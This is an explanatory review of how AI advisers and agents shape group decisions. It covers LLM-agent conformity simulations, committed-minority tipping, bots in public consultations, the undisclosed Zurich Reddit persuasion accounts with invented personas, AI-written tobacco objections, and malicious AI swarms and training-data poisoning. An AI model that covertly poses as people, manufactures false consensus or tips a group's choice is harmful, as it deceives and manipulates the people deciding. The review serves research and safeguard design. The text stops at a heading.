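When an adviser is no more accurate than the group's members, most of the loss in the group's accuracy occurs before a majority consults it. If five of the eleven members follow the adviser and it is wrong, the other six must all be right to outvote them, which happens less than 5% of the time.

A clearly better adviser improves the committee's decisions, and it helps slightly more when only some members follow it, because the others can sometimes correct it. With five followers, the adviser has to be right about 74% of the time for the committee to do as well as it would without it. Current models may well be that reliable on many factual questions. Questions of taste or values may have no right answer, in which case the shared adviser replaces several people's preferences with its own.

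Discussion might not reveal that members got their arguments from the same AI agent. If the chair asks for their reasons, each can give a fluent and sensible answer. In the trial, most people reused the agent's arguments without mentioning it, so colleagues could mistake one argument repeated by five people for five independent conclusions. This could happen even with no AI agent in the room. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of false consensus if many teams use one model with the same default preferences.

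Research on how AI agents analyse data suggests that their defaults can be narrower than people's choices. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares statistical models built by two AI coding agents with those human researchers had built for the same question. Thirty-two decisions appeared in the human models but in neither agent's, while only four were common in both agents' models and rare in people's. Using a second company's agent might therefore add less variety than a committee would hope. However, both agents received the same prompt, whereas committee members would each word their own.

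How people prompt AI agents can greatly affect what the agents conclude. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths (2026)*, agents given different personas reached different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data, in line with their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with different ideologies. Of the agents' reports, 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

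Members whose assistants know their views may therefore receive quite different advice from the same model. Their errors would be less correlated, but each member might become surer of the opinion they already had. The five supporters of supplier B would arrive with five well-written cases for B, and the six supporters of A, who had only mildly preferred it, might be less willing to give way. Johnson's pairs behaved somewhat like this when they could consult the agent in private.

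## Simulations with AI agents and bots

Researchers can study how an AI agent responds to other members by building groups of only AI agents. In the older models, members followed a rule the researcher wrote, whereas in these simulations a language model makes each choice. The results are therefore evidence of how an AI participant might behave in a committee, but much weaker evidence of how the human members would behave.

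### A group bias that no single agent has

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) study AI agents without treating them as stand-ins for people. They had 24 copies of one model play a naming game much like Centola's, except that agents earned points instead of money for matching a random partner's choice. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but never mentioned a wider group. With ten names available, groups built from each of four models settled on a single name, and groups from three of the models did so within about 15 rounds.

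The researchers then allowed only two names, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. The bias comes from how agents react to a mixed history. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, returned to M 85% of the time. When the order was reversed, agents returned to Q only 45% of the time. Each extra use of M makes the next match on M more likely, so a small asymmetry can decide the whole group's choice.

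The effect was less clear for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs. Unbiased groups would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Still, the Llama result suggests that questioning an AI agent alone may not reveal favouritism. An agent might show no preference between two suppliers when questioned alone, while several copies talking to each other reliably choose the same one.

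### How many committed agents overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues next started groups in full agreement on one of two names and added committed agents that always used the other. On their own, groups tended to settle on the name M.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
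| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, while overturning M among Llama 2 agents took a committed majority of two thirds. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is close to the 25% in Centola's experiment with people, but this could easily be a coincidence, since the other results range from zero to 67%.

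The rows are not strictly comparable. The Llama 3 groups were twice as large, their agents remembered three interactions instead of five, and each of their results comes from three runs instead of ten. For the other models, the researchers counted an attempt as a failure if the group had not switched within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. Even so, the difference between the two names within one model shows that the critical mass depends on which name the minority promotes. A few agents can easily move a group to an option it already leans towards.

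### The same agents in larger groups

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) varied the number of agents. An agent with two words to choose from and a memory of five interactions can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each history, then simulated agents from these records without running the model again. According to Quadir, this let them study groups of up to a million agents.

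The simulations used word pairs with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where they had none. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group's choice also depended on the model. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT and Llama groups on "his", although single agents of all four models began with nearly the same preferences.

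The outcome becomes more predictable as the group grows. A few lucky matches early on can decide which word wins in a small group, but in a large one this luck averages out and the agents' systematic tendencies determine the result. For one word pair, GPT groups chose the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

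The "misalignment" in the title is a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what the group chooses, not a departure from human values. Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the results don't show what two agents would do among nine people. They suggest that an organisation planning to include five agents in a discussion should test five together, because a test of one or two could miss the effect.

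### How strongly agents follow a majority

Agents in the naming game see only their past partners' choices, but a committee member usually has some idea of what everyone thinks. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) at the University of Konstanz showed agents the whole group's opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others and their current choices between two options, then made its own choice. The agents had no reason to favour either option.

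Let m be the share of the group supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The researchers call β the majority force. At β = 0, an agent chooses either option with equal probability. Near an even split, an agent with β = 1 chooses each option about in proportion to its support, while a higher β produces conformist copying, in which the agent favors the majority more than proportionally. If 55% of the group supports the first option, m = 0.1. With β at 3.75, the value the researchers used to reproduce how quickly GPT-4 Turbo groups agreed, an agent then chooses the first option about 68% of the time.

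Larger groups need a stronger majority force (β) to reach full agreement. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other option with a probability of roughly e^(−2β), so in a big enough group at least one agent nearly always does. Groups therefore become unanimous quickly only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of their size. This threshold is about 1.2 for 11 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

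For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so the two effects together limited how large a group could be and still reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, while two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, failed to agree in any of 20 runs with 50 agents. The limit rose with a model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

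The researchers compare these limits with the limit of roughly 200 people for a cohesive informal human group. That figure is based on how many relationships people can maintain, and no people did the agents' task, so the claim that agents can coordinate in larger groups than humans can rests more on analogy than on measurement. The more useful finding for committees is that more capable models tended to follow the majority more closely.

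### Stuck on the option they disfavour

Most committees choose between options that a model might have a leaning about. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from tea or coffee to gun control. They added a bias, h, to the formula:

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

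A positive h favours the first option. If β is high enough and h small enough, a group that starts with a large majority for the second option stays there, even though its members lean towards the first. At β = 2, this can happen even if each agent would choose the first option as much as 74% of the time in an evenly divided group. At β = 3, the limit is 93%, so stronger conformity can override quite firm leanings.

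Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents behaved as the formula predicts. When opinion was evenly split at the start, they always came to support gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. When 90% of the agents initially favored classification by biological sex, virtually every group kept that position. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the bias was strong enough that groups chose renewables from any starting split. Gemma groups could get stuck on the opinion they were biased against, as they did on gender identity, for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model.

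Stubborn agents can have the same effect even if they are present only temporarily. When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones on the gender question, the group changed sides and did not change back after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In the most vulnerable cases, a stubborn share below 10% was enough to tip a group. If these results carry over to committees with several AI participants, removing a manipulative agent partway through a discussion may not undo its influence.

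These agents are unusually compliant because they had no access to their own previous opinions, and so had no position to defend. The prompt listed everyone else's opinion but not the agent's own, and the agents had no memory.

### A minority of "no" and a minority of "yes"

The prompts in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) did include the agent's supposed previous answer, along with a yes-or-no question and the percentage of its peers who disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically changed its answer only when more than 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini often did so at 40% to 50%, so a minority could be enough.

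The threshold also depended on the question and the starting answer. On questions about its values, Gemini changed a "yes" at 85% disagreement and a "no" at 63%. The pattern reversed for questions about feelings, where it changed a "yes" at 63% and a "no" at 93%.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then placed 100 agents in ten different networks and asked them whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. Twenty agents, chosen at random, started with one answer and 80 with the other. They ran each combination ten times.

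When the 20 agents in the minority held "yes", they switched to the majority's view in every run on every network, usually within four or five rounds. A "no" minority often survived, and in three networks, including the one where every agent could see all the others, the group never reached consensus. In a ring-like lattice, where agents had links only to those nearby, the "no" minority always disappeared, in about five rounds.

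Gemini's thresholds on this question help explain the difference. Half the agents abandoned "yes" at 55% disagreement, but abandoning "no" took 95%. Opposition of 80% is therefore well above the threshold for a "yes" minority but below it for a "no" minority. On the lattice, the "no" camp probably shrinks gradually because some of its agents happen to have almost no allies nearby. Once they switch to "yes", their remaining "no" neighbours have fewer allies too.

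An AI participant could therefore behave differently if a committee asks "Should we keep supplier A?" rather than "Should we drop supplier A?" The experiment tested its networks on only one question, so it doesn't show how often wording has such a large effect.

### Conformist or stubborn

Suppose the supplier committee shows an AI participant that six members support A and five support B. An agent with the Konstanz prompt, no bias and β = 3.75 would back A about 66% of the time, much like an uninformed member who helps the majority. With a modest bias towards B (h = −0.1), it would back each option about half the time. If the prompt instead reminded the agent that it had already chosen B, and it switched only when at least 70% of the others disagreed, it would stay with B because only 55% do. It would then add to the minority even though nobody had told it to be stubborn.

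It is less clear how agents respond when one option is plainly wrong. Psychologists study this in people with the Asch experiment, in which confederates unanimously give a wrong answer to an easy visual question. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), two Llama models went along with the wrong answer in less than 1% of trials. Another model, gpt-oss-120B, conformed only when the prompt named the experiment, presumably because it had learned from its training data how participants are supposed to behave. But *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes follow-up work to the Konstanz research that suggests peer pressure can lead models to adopt incorrect answers.

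These results make it unsafe to treat an AI participant as neutral just because nobody has given it a goal. The models are mostly from 2024 and 2025, so their thresholds may not apply to current models. A committee would have to test the agent it plans to use, with the prompt and the kind of question it will face.

### Bots among simulated people

Other simulations put bots among agents that represent people and follow simple rules. In a 2019 University of Duisburg-Essen simulation with 1,000 virtual users, even a few bots could be enough to swing opinion, according to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019).

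Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, asked how active such bots should be. Each simulated person holds several beliefs and is linked to nearby people on a ring. When one person sends another a belief they differ on, the receiver adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs they have in common. The bot sends out its own beliefs and never changes them.

Bots that had fewer links and sent fewer messages spread their beliefs further. Suppose two friends agree on four beliefs out of five, so each has an 80% chance of persuading the other on the fifth. If an active bot quickly changes three of the shared beliefs in one friend, the two agree on only one, and the chance falls to 20%. The bot has persuaded its contact, but that person is now much less likely to pass its beliefs on to others. Very active bots also influenced fewer of their direct contacts, who tended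 to drop the bot's beliefs when their friends did not share them.

This conflicts with a warning from De Marzo and colleagues that a minority can make itself look larger by posting more. The results differ because the Konstanz agents respond to every opinion on the list, while people in the bot model pay less attention to those who disagree with them, so their opinions can move too far away to be influenced. An online forum is probably more like the bot model. In a committee that has to hear everyone out, a talkative agent may be the greater risk.

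Other researchers have modeled how many bots it takes to make people cooperate when each has a reason not to. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, derived mathematically that cooperation is highest at an intermediate share of agents. They placed the agents at random, so their result doesn't show where to put them. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, also found that in some games a minority of agents could bring about full cooperation while a larger number could disrupt it. In their model, agents at well-connected points had more influence.

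Experiments with people support the idea that a few bots can be enough to increase cooperation. In Shirado and Christakis's partner-choice experiment, with 1,024 people in 64 networks, even a single bot could do so. The tangram results fit these models less well, because agreement recovered when agents became the large majority, which would not be expected if an intermediate share were best. Cooperation also benefits the whole group, so these models provide little evidence about steering a committee towards an option that half its members oppose.

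### Where people respond differently

In both simulations of AI agents and experiments with people, a committed minority can shift a group's consensus. The findings differ on what protects a group's members. Fixed networks can stabilise cooperation among people, but *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) reports that they do not stabilise it among agents.

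Another apparent difference is that a single ally makes people much less likely to conform but has little effect on the Konstanz agents. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts that people in Asch's experiments conformed about 32% of the time against a unanimous group, but only 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. Under the Konstanz formula, with β = 3.75, an agent facing eight others would join a unanimous group 99.9% of the time, and still 99.6% of the time if one of the eight dissented. The comparison is rough, because Asch's participants could see the right answer while the agents were choosing between arbitrary options. People also respond to who is in the majority. In a later version of the experiment, 58% conformed to members of their own group and 8% to outsiders, whereas the Konstanz agents saw only random names.

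Simulations without people can't show whether a committee would treat an AI participant as a member or an outsider. If the committee sees it as an outsider, its agreement with the majority might put little pressure on a doubtful member. But if the AI is the first to back that member's view, its support might let them hold out.

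## Cases and warnings from outside the laboratory

AI has already taken part in an online debate forum, public consultations and company meetings, where people had real interests at stake. Investigators can often establish whether AI was present and whether people failed to notice it, but they have much less evidence about whether it changed the outcome.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on a debate forum

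People post opinions on the Reddit forum r/changemyview and invite others to argue them out of those opinions. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reports that a University of Zurich team secretly posted AI-generated comments there from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

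The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments. The researchers measured success in deltas, symbols that thread starters give to commenters who changed or seriously challenged their view. In a draft of their results, they reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

Even if that figure is right, it applies to individuals who had asked for counterarguments. The forum makes no collective decisions, so there was no consensus to steer. Invented life stories may also explain part of the advantage, because honest commenters cannot make up a biography to suit their argument.

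Most of the forum's users seem not to have noticed, much as volunteers in laboratory discussions struggled to tell which teammates were AI. Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media report. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other people without telling its owner. The filters may have reacted to spam-like behaviour rather than AI writing, and people could have read many of the comments before the bans.

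The moderators explained that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission for the experiment, in an announcement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). The researchers replied that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the university promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such studies, and said that the researchers had chosen not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, as 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports.

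The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without deceiving anyone, by using an archive of the forum. But an archive cannot show how a live discussion changes when AI accounts join it, and the Zurich team's methods make it unlikely that anyone will soon get permission to study this.

### Bots in a vaping consultation

Public consultations are closer to group decisions, because officials use them to judge what people want. In late 2023, the UK government asked the public about measures against smoking and youth vaping. Its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) records 118,756 responses, of which officials identified 90,835 as automated. The automated responses did not follow the path a person would take through the form, and many were duplicates sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses.

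Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore later studied the episode, and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises their findings. Almost all the automated responses opposed the restrictions on disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports the study's finding that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the bots had been counted, but that 79.6% were in favour once the bots were excluded.

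It is unclear whether AI was involved. *The Guardian* called the senders AI bots, but the researchers do not say what technology the senders used. Every automated response consisted only of ticked boxes, which a simple script could have produced. The researchers could not identify who was responsible. They also could not check the government's classification, because the government refused to release the underlying data.

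Officials identified the b‌ots' responses and excluded them before the analysis, so they probably did not change the decision. The government went ahead with a ban on disposable vapes. Even an undetected campaign might have had little effect, because the government had announced legislation covering most of its proposals on 7 November, a month before the consultation closed.

### A tool that wrote people's objections

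In 2026, the European Commission was preparing stricter tobacco rules and had invited free-text comments. Philip Morris International put up posters in tobacco shops with codes that led to a tool called "Your Voice Your Choice". The tool asked multiple-choice questions and then wrote a first-person response, with reasons, for the user to submit. Responses that give reasons are harder to set aside than ticked boxes alone.

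The European Commission received more than 80,000 responses on EU tobacco rules in a month, while 97% of similar consultations get fewer than 1,000. The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer ran about 65,000 of them through software that detects AI writing. NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions* (2026) reports that 35% were very likely AI-written throughout, including 71% of the 786 Dutch responses. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026) puts the overall share at about 30%. Neither figure measures Philip Morris's campaign alone, because detectors make mistakes and some people may have used other AI tools to translate or edit their own responses.

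The evidence about the tool itself is stronger. Eleven of the 12 "important aspects" that users could select produced arguments against stricter rules. When the journalists tested the tool automatically, its texts often included arguments the user had not selected, such as that stricter rules could backfire. Of 370 Dutch responses that the journalists linked to the tool with high confidence, only six supported tighter regulation.

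In *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, Torbidoni (2026) reports the company's response that users could edit the text and decide what to include. The company has a point about the six in 370. People who scan a code in a tobacco shop are likely to oppose stricter rules anyway, so the figure does not show that the tool changed anyone's mind. But the added arguments did change what people appeared to think, at least when they submitted the text unedited. The tool may also have brought in people who would not otherwise have responded.

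AI was clearly used in this case, and its use soon came to light. On 11 June, a motion in the Dutch parliament, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026), described the tool, named British American Tobacco as using a similar one, and argued that such tools turn citizens into a channel for the companies' views. The Dutch advertising watchdog later reprimanded Philip Morris for breaching the ban on tobacco advertising, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*.

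There is no evidence yet that the campaign changed the rules. The Commission has said that it will take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses. Beckett, who campaigns for nicotine products as a safer alternative to smoking, complains in *A story of two consultations* that the Commission's summary covers the 41,694 replies to a separate questionnaire but leaves out the 82,087 free-text comments. Beckett sees the omission as deliberate. If the Commission ignores the comments when it drafts the law, neither the campaign nor the people who wrote their own comments will have any effect on it.

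### Thousands of emails before a close vote

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that the agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, a number its spokesperson called unusually high. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns.

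The AI's role is in dispute. Planning Magazine writes only that an AI platform "may have helped" generate the emails, and CiviClick denies using AI to fabricate messages or sending any without consent. Agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, three said they knew nothing about the comments submitted in their names. These replies are worrying, but they come from very few people and concern consent rather than the use of AI. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

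The outcome is more likely to have changed in this case than in any of the others, because the vote was close and the board had not discounted the emails beforehand. If a tie would also have defeated the rules, two of the seven opponents would have had to vote the other way for the rules to pass. But the opponents may have had other reasons to vote no, such as the cost to households or pressure from industry. *Planning Magazine* says the emails swayed the decision, but the public evidence cannot establish this.

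### AI in workplace meetings

There is even less evidence about workplace meetings. *From Human Gatherings to Human–Agent Meetings* (2026), a commentary in the journal *Small Group Research*, argues that AI may be changing how teams function by entering meetings directly, through note-taking bots and live summaries. The commentary gives a reason to study such meetings but does not measure what happens in them.

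For SKAI, the AI on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, the first two questions have clear answers but the third does not. Ordinary AI note-takers are harder to assess. Members can see them on the call but may not notice a mistake in the recap, so disclosing an AI's presence does not reveal its influence.

### The argument about coordinated AI personas

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of operations more capable than any of these. Their article, published in *Science* in 2026, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The Zurich accounts do not meet this definition because people reviewed their comments and the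 accounts used only one platform.

According to the paper, such a swarm could manufacture "synthetic consensus", the appearance that many independent people agree. The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| One operator runs many accounts that pass for different people | Observed on Reddit, with 34 supervised accounts |
| The accounts coordinate and adapt largely by themselves | Forecast |
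| They express one view in many communities, so it looks widely shared | Cruder versions observed in consultations; forecast for adaptive agents |
| People move towards the view that looks popular | Observed in laboratory experiments |
| People repeat the view until it has real majority support | Forecast |

The Copenhagen quiz experiment supports the fourth step, since voters gave up correct answers after seeing that they were unpopular. The fifth step is the most speculative. Schroeder and colleagues cite Centola's naming experiment as evidence that swarms could tip social norms, but in that experiment the committed minority had to make up about a quarter of the group. An operator might reach that share in a small online community, but hardly in a whole country. Centola's players also earned money by matching each other, while people who disagree about politics often have good reasons to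 keep disagreeing.

The article also describes an indirect route, in which an operator floods the web with text aimed less at people than at the programs that collect training data for language models. Schroeder and colleagues think this tactic is probably already in use, citing the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. If the tactic works, it could influence a committee whose members all consult the same model, without any false persona joining their discussion.

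Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms are designed and run. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines influence operations in Mali and Ethiopia, likewise describes the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Schroeder and colleagues provide the best evidence for doubting their own forecast. In 2016, a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency ran a large influence operation on Twitter. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A sceptic can argue that operations like this fail because they get too little attention, rather than because they have too little content. People would not have more time to read messages just because AI made them easier to write.

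Persuasion may be weak even when the messages reach people. Only about one in ten of Lee and Lee's participants changed sides on a question of value after several rounds of argument from AI agents. People also discount sources they distrust, as many players in the tangram game did with suspected AIs. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the public is growing more sceptical of unverified content. If people come to assume that anonymous accounts are fake, even a thousand of them may have little influence.

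Schroeder and colleagues reply that the 2016 operation depended on human staff, who were expensive and slow to adapt, whereas AI agents could test and revise messages continually. That is a plausible claim about what operators could do, but nobody has shown that AI agents would have produced an effect in 2016.

The sceptical case is strongest for mass opinion on social media and weaker for consultations. An official who must process every response cannot skip any, so a campaign doesn't have to compete for attention in the same way. It also doesn't have to persuade the public if it can persuade officials that the public already agrees. Discounting anonymous responses protects officials from that mistake, but it also discounts real people who write in. In a committee, everyone hears everyone, so a participant has no trouble reaching the whole group, but a stranger cannot simply join. The threat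 there comes more from AI that the committee has invited.

### Why these cases rarely show causation

Field cases usually lack a comparison because real groups decide only once, often under several influences. Campaigns also tend to appear where opinion is already divided and money is at stake, so the conditions behind a close or surprising result may have attracted the campaign rather than resulted from it.

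The known cases are also a biased sample because, as Maani told *The Guardian*, "what we can't catch, we don't know about". The vaping bots were easy to spot and had no apparent effect on the decision, but they are weak evidence about campaigns that are harder to spot. They also don't justify assuming that many successful campaigns remain hidden.

Better records would help. They would have to identify which contributions came from AI, who saw them and when, and what those people thought beforehand. They would also need a comparison, which differs from case to case.

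| Case | Comparison that could show an effect |
|---|---|
| Debate forum | similar threads, chosen at random, without AI comments |
| Vaping consultation | officials' recommendations with and without the automated responses |
| EU tobacco rules | responses from similar people who wrote without the tool, and the Commission's drafts before and after reading the comments |
| California vote | board members' positions before the emails arrived, and a log of what each member read |
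| Meetings with an AI note-taker | similar meetings, chosen at random, with a human note-taker |

To test how suspected AI comments affect a consultation, a government could give one team of analysts all the responses and another team the responses without those comments, then compare the teams' recommendations. This would measure the effect on the analysts' advice, but not on the ministers who receive it.

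Workplace meetings are the easiest place to run a proper test, since a company already controls which tools its staff use. It could randomly choose before each meeting whether an AI or a person writes the recap, record every meeting, and later compare the recaps with what members had agreed. It would also have to track what it did afterward, because a mistake in a recap changes a decision only if people act on it.

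## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested few safeguards in groups that include both people and AI, so much of the evidence comes from animals, human-only groups, or individuals consulting an AI adviser. This evidence still suggests which routes of influence each safeguard would block and which it would leave open.

### Adding members with no stake

In the 2011 models and fish trials, members without a preference reduced a stubborn minority's influence by copying the more common option. A human group could try to get the same effect by inviting outsiders, perhaps citizens chosen by lot. Sueur, Bousquet and colleagues (2021), in *Improving human collective decision-making through animal and artificial intelligence*, recommend such lotteries for public decisions, partly because different animals take the lead at different times. They suggest that chance differences in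 need and knowledge determine which animals signal a preference, much as a lottery would. The comparison is loose, because a hungry animal puts itself forward instead of being picked at random.

A lottery mainly stops one side from filling the room with its supporters, but it does not select neutral participants. If a town is split 60 to 40 over closing a road, a fair sample of residents will be split in roughly the same way. To find people with no stake, the organisers would have to look outside the town, and residents might reasonably object to strangers deciding about their street.

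It is unclear whether neutral people would side with a human majority or with a confident AI that disagreed with the majority. Studies of individuals suggest that the AI would strongly influence them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people with weak initial beliefs changed their minds much more after reading an AI's answer than people with strong ones. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which access to AI advice almost ended people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy only partly restored that willingness. A neutral group member who consults an AI before a meeting may therefore arrive with an opinion.

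Outsiders may also be more open to influence because they know less. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), less experienced investors felt more influenced by an AI than more experienced investors did, by about half a standard deviation. They also moved further towards its advice, but that difference was smaller and statistically significant in only some analyses.

None of these participants could see what a human majority thought, so the studies show how strong the AI's influence is but not whether a majority could counter it. Letting neutral members hear the other people before the AI is a sensible precaution, but it will not help if the majority says little.

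### Using AI agents as the neutral members

AI agents cost less than citizens, and many models do tend to follow a majority. But ten people with no view will lean in different directions and largely cancel each other out, while ten copies of one model may all lean the same way. If n members' judgements have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as informative as averaging this many independent judgements:

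n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the committee added ten agents whose opinions had a correlation of 0.5, it would gain the equivalent of 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent opinions. If the agents' shared leaning matched the minority's, they would strengthen the group they were added to balance.

Interviewing one agent beforehand might not reveal the leaning, since the Llama agents in the naming game showed a preference only as a group. A simple program with no opinion about suppliers could avoid the problem by picking three members at random and copying whatever most of them favour. But a committee that knows its members' opinions well enough to run this program could just count them, which would be quicker and also show how close the two sides are.

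Another safeguard is to have the AI abstain when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that abstention made people with low perceived expertise less likely to accept the advice the AI did give. Experts became more likely to accept it, apparently only after they had seen the AI abstain. An AI that abstains might therefore have less influence over neutral outsiders and more over the specialists whom others trust.

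### Limiting agent share, speaking time and persistence

Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the share of AI agents low when a group's agreement should come from its human members, which fits their result with three agents among 24 members. They also suggest an intermediate share when a group needs to avoid agreeing too early. This suggestion has less support, because the experiment did not show that disagreement improved anyone's thinking.

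A limit on agents in the whole group can also leave them concentrated in smaller groups. Suppose 21 people and three agents sit at four tables of six. If the organisers assign seats at random, there is a 57% chance that at least two agents will share a table, making up a third or more of it. The organisers should instead seat each agent at a different table.

Limiting speaking time can help keep a view from seeming popular just because people hear it often. Software can easily enforce a limit, and the wordy facilitators in the charity experiment suggest one is needed. But a limit does little about a short message at an important moment, such as a two-line summary just before the vote.

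An AI's influence may depend more on what it says than on how long it speaks. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations on moral choices had little effect without reasons, but with reasons they produced about as much conformity as a human majority did. A group could reduce an AI's influence by letting it give only answers without reasons, but members would have no argument to check. Limiting how often the AI repeats itself seems better, because it can still give its reasons once for people to examine.

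Organisers can also instruct an agent to give way more readily. Chen's accommodating agents had less influence over content, but an agent with this instruction might abandon a correct objection as easily as a mistaken one. Being accommodating could also increase an agent's influence, since the robot guppy led better when it adjusted to being avoided. Asking an AI to sound less certain may have only a modest effect. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, people rated the AI's influence at about 57 on average when its wording was tentative, and 62 or 63 when it was more confident.

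### Disclosing which members are AI

People in the tangram game were less willing to copy partners they took for AIs. Disclosing which participants are AIs lets every member apply this caution, including those who would have guessed wrong. It also protects people whom others might mistake for AIs.

People's caution toward labeled AI agents may weaken where AI is common. It reversed among the six people in the group with 18 agents, but this may be because the game paid players to match their partners, who were mostly AIs. If the reversal also occurs in ordinary discussions, labels will protect people least in groups with the most agents.

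A label can also make an AI more persuasive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, people who saw only an AI's answers dismissed it as a "soulless machine", while those who also saw its reasons considered it rational and unbiased. An AI with a reputation for accuracy might gain more influence from its label than it loses. The label should at least name the model and the organisation operating it, so that members can tell when AI participants come from the same source.

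### What EU law requires

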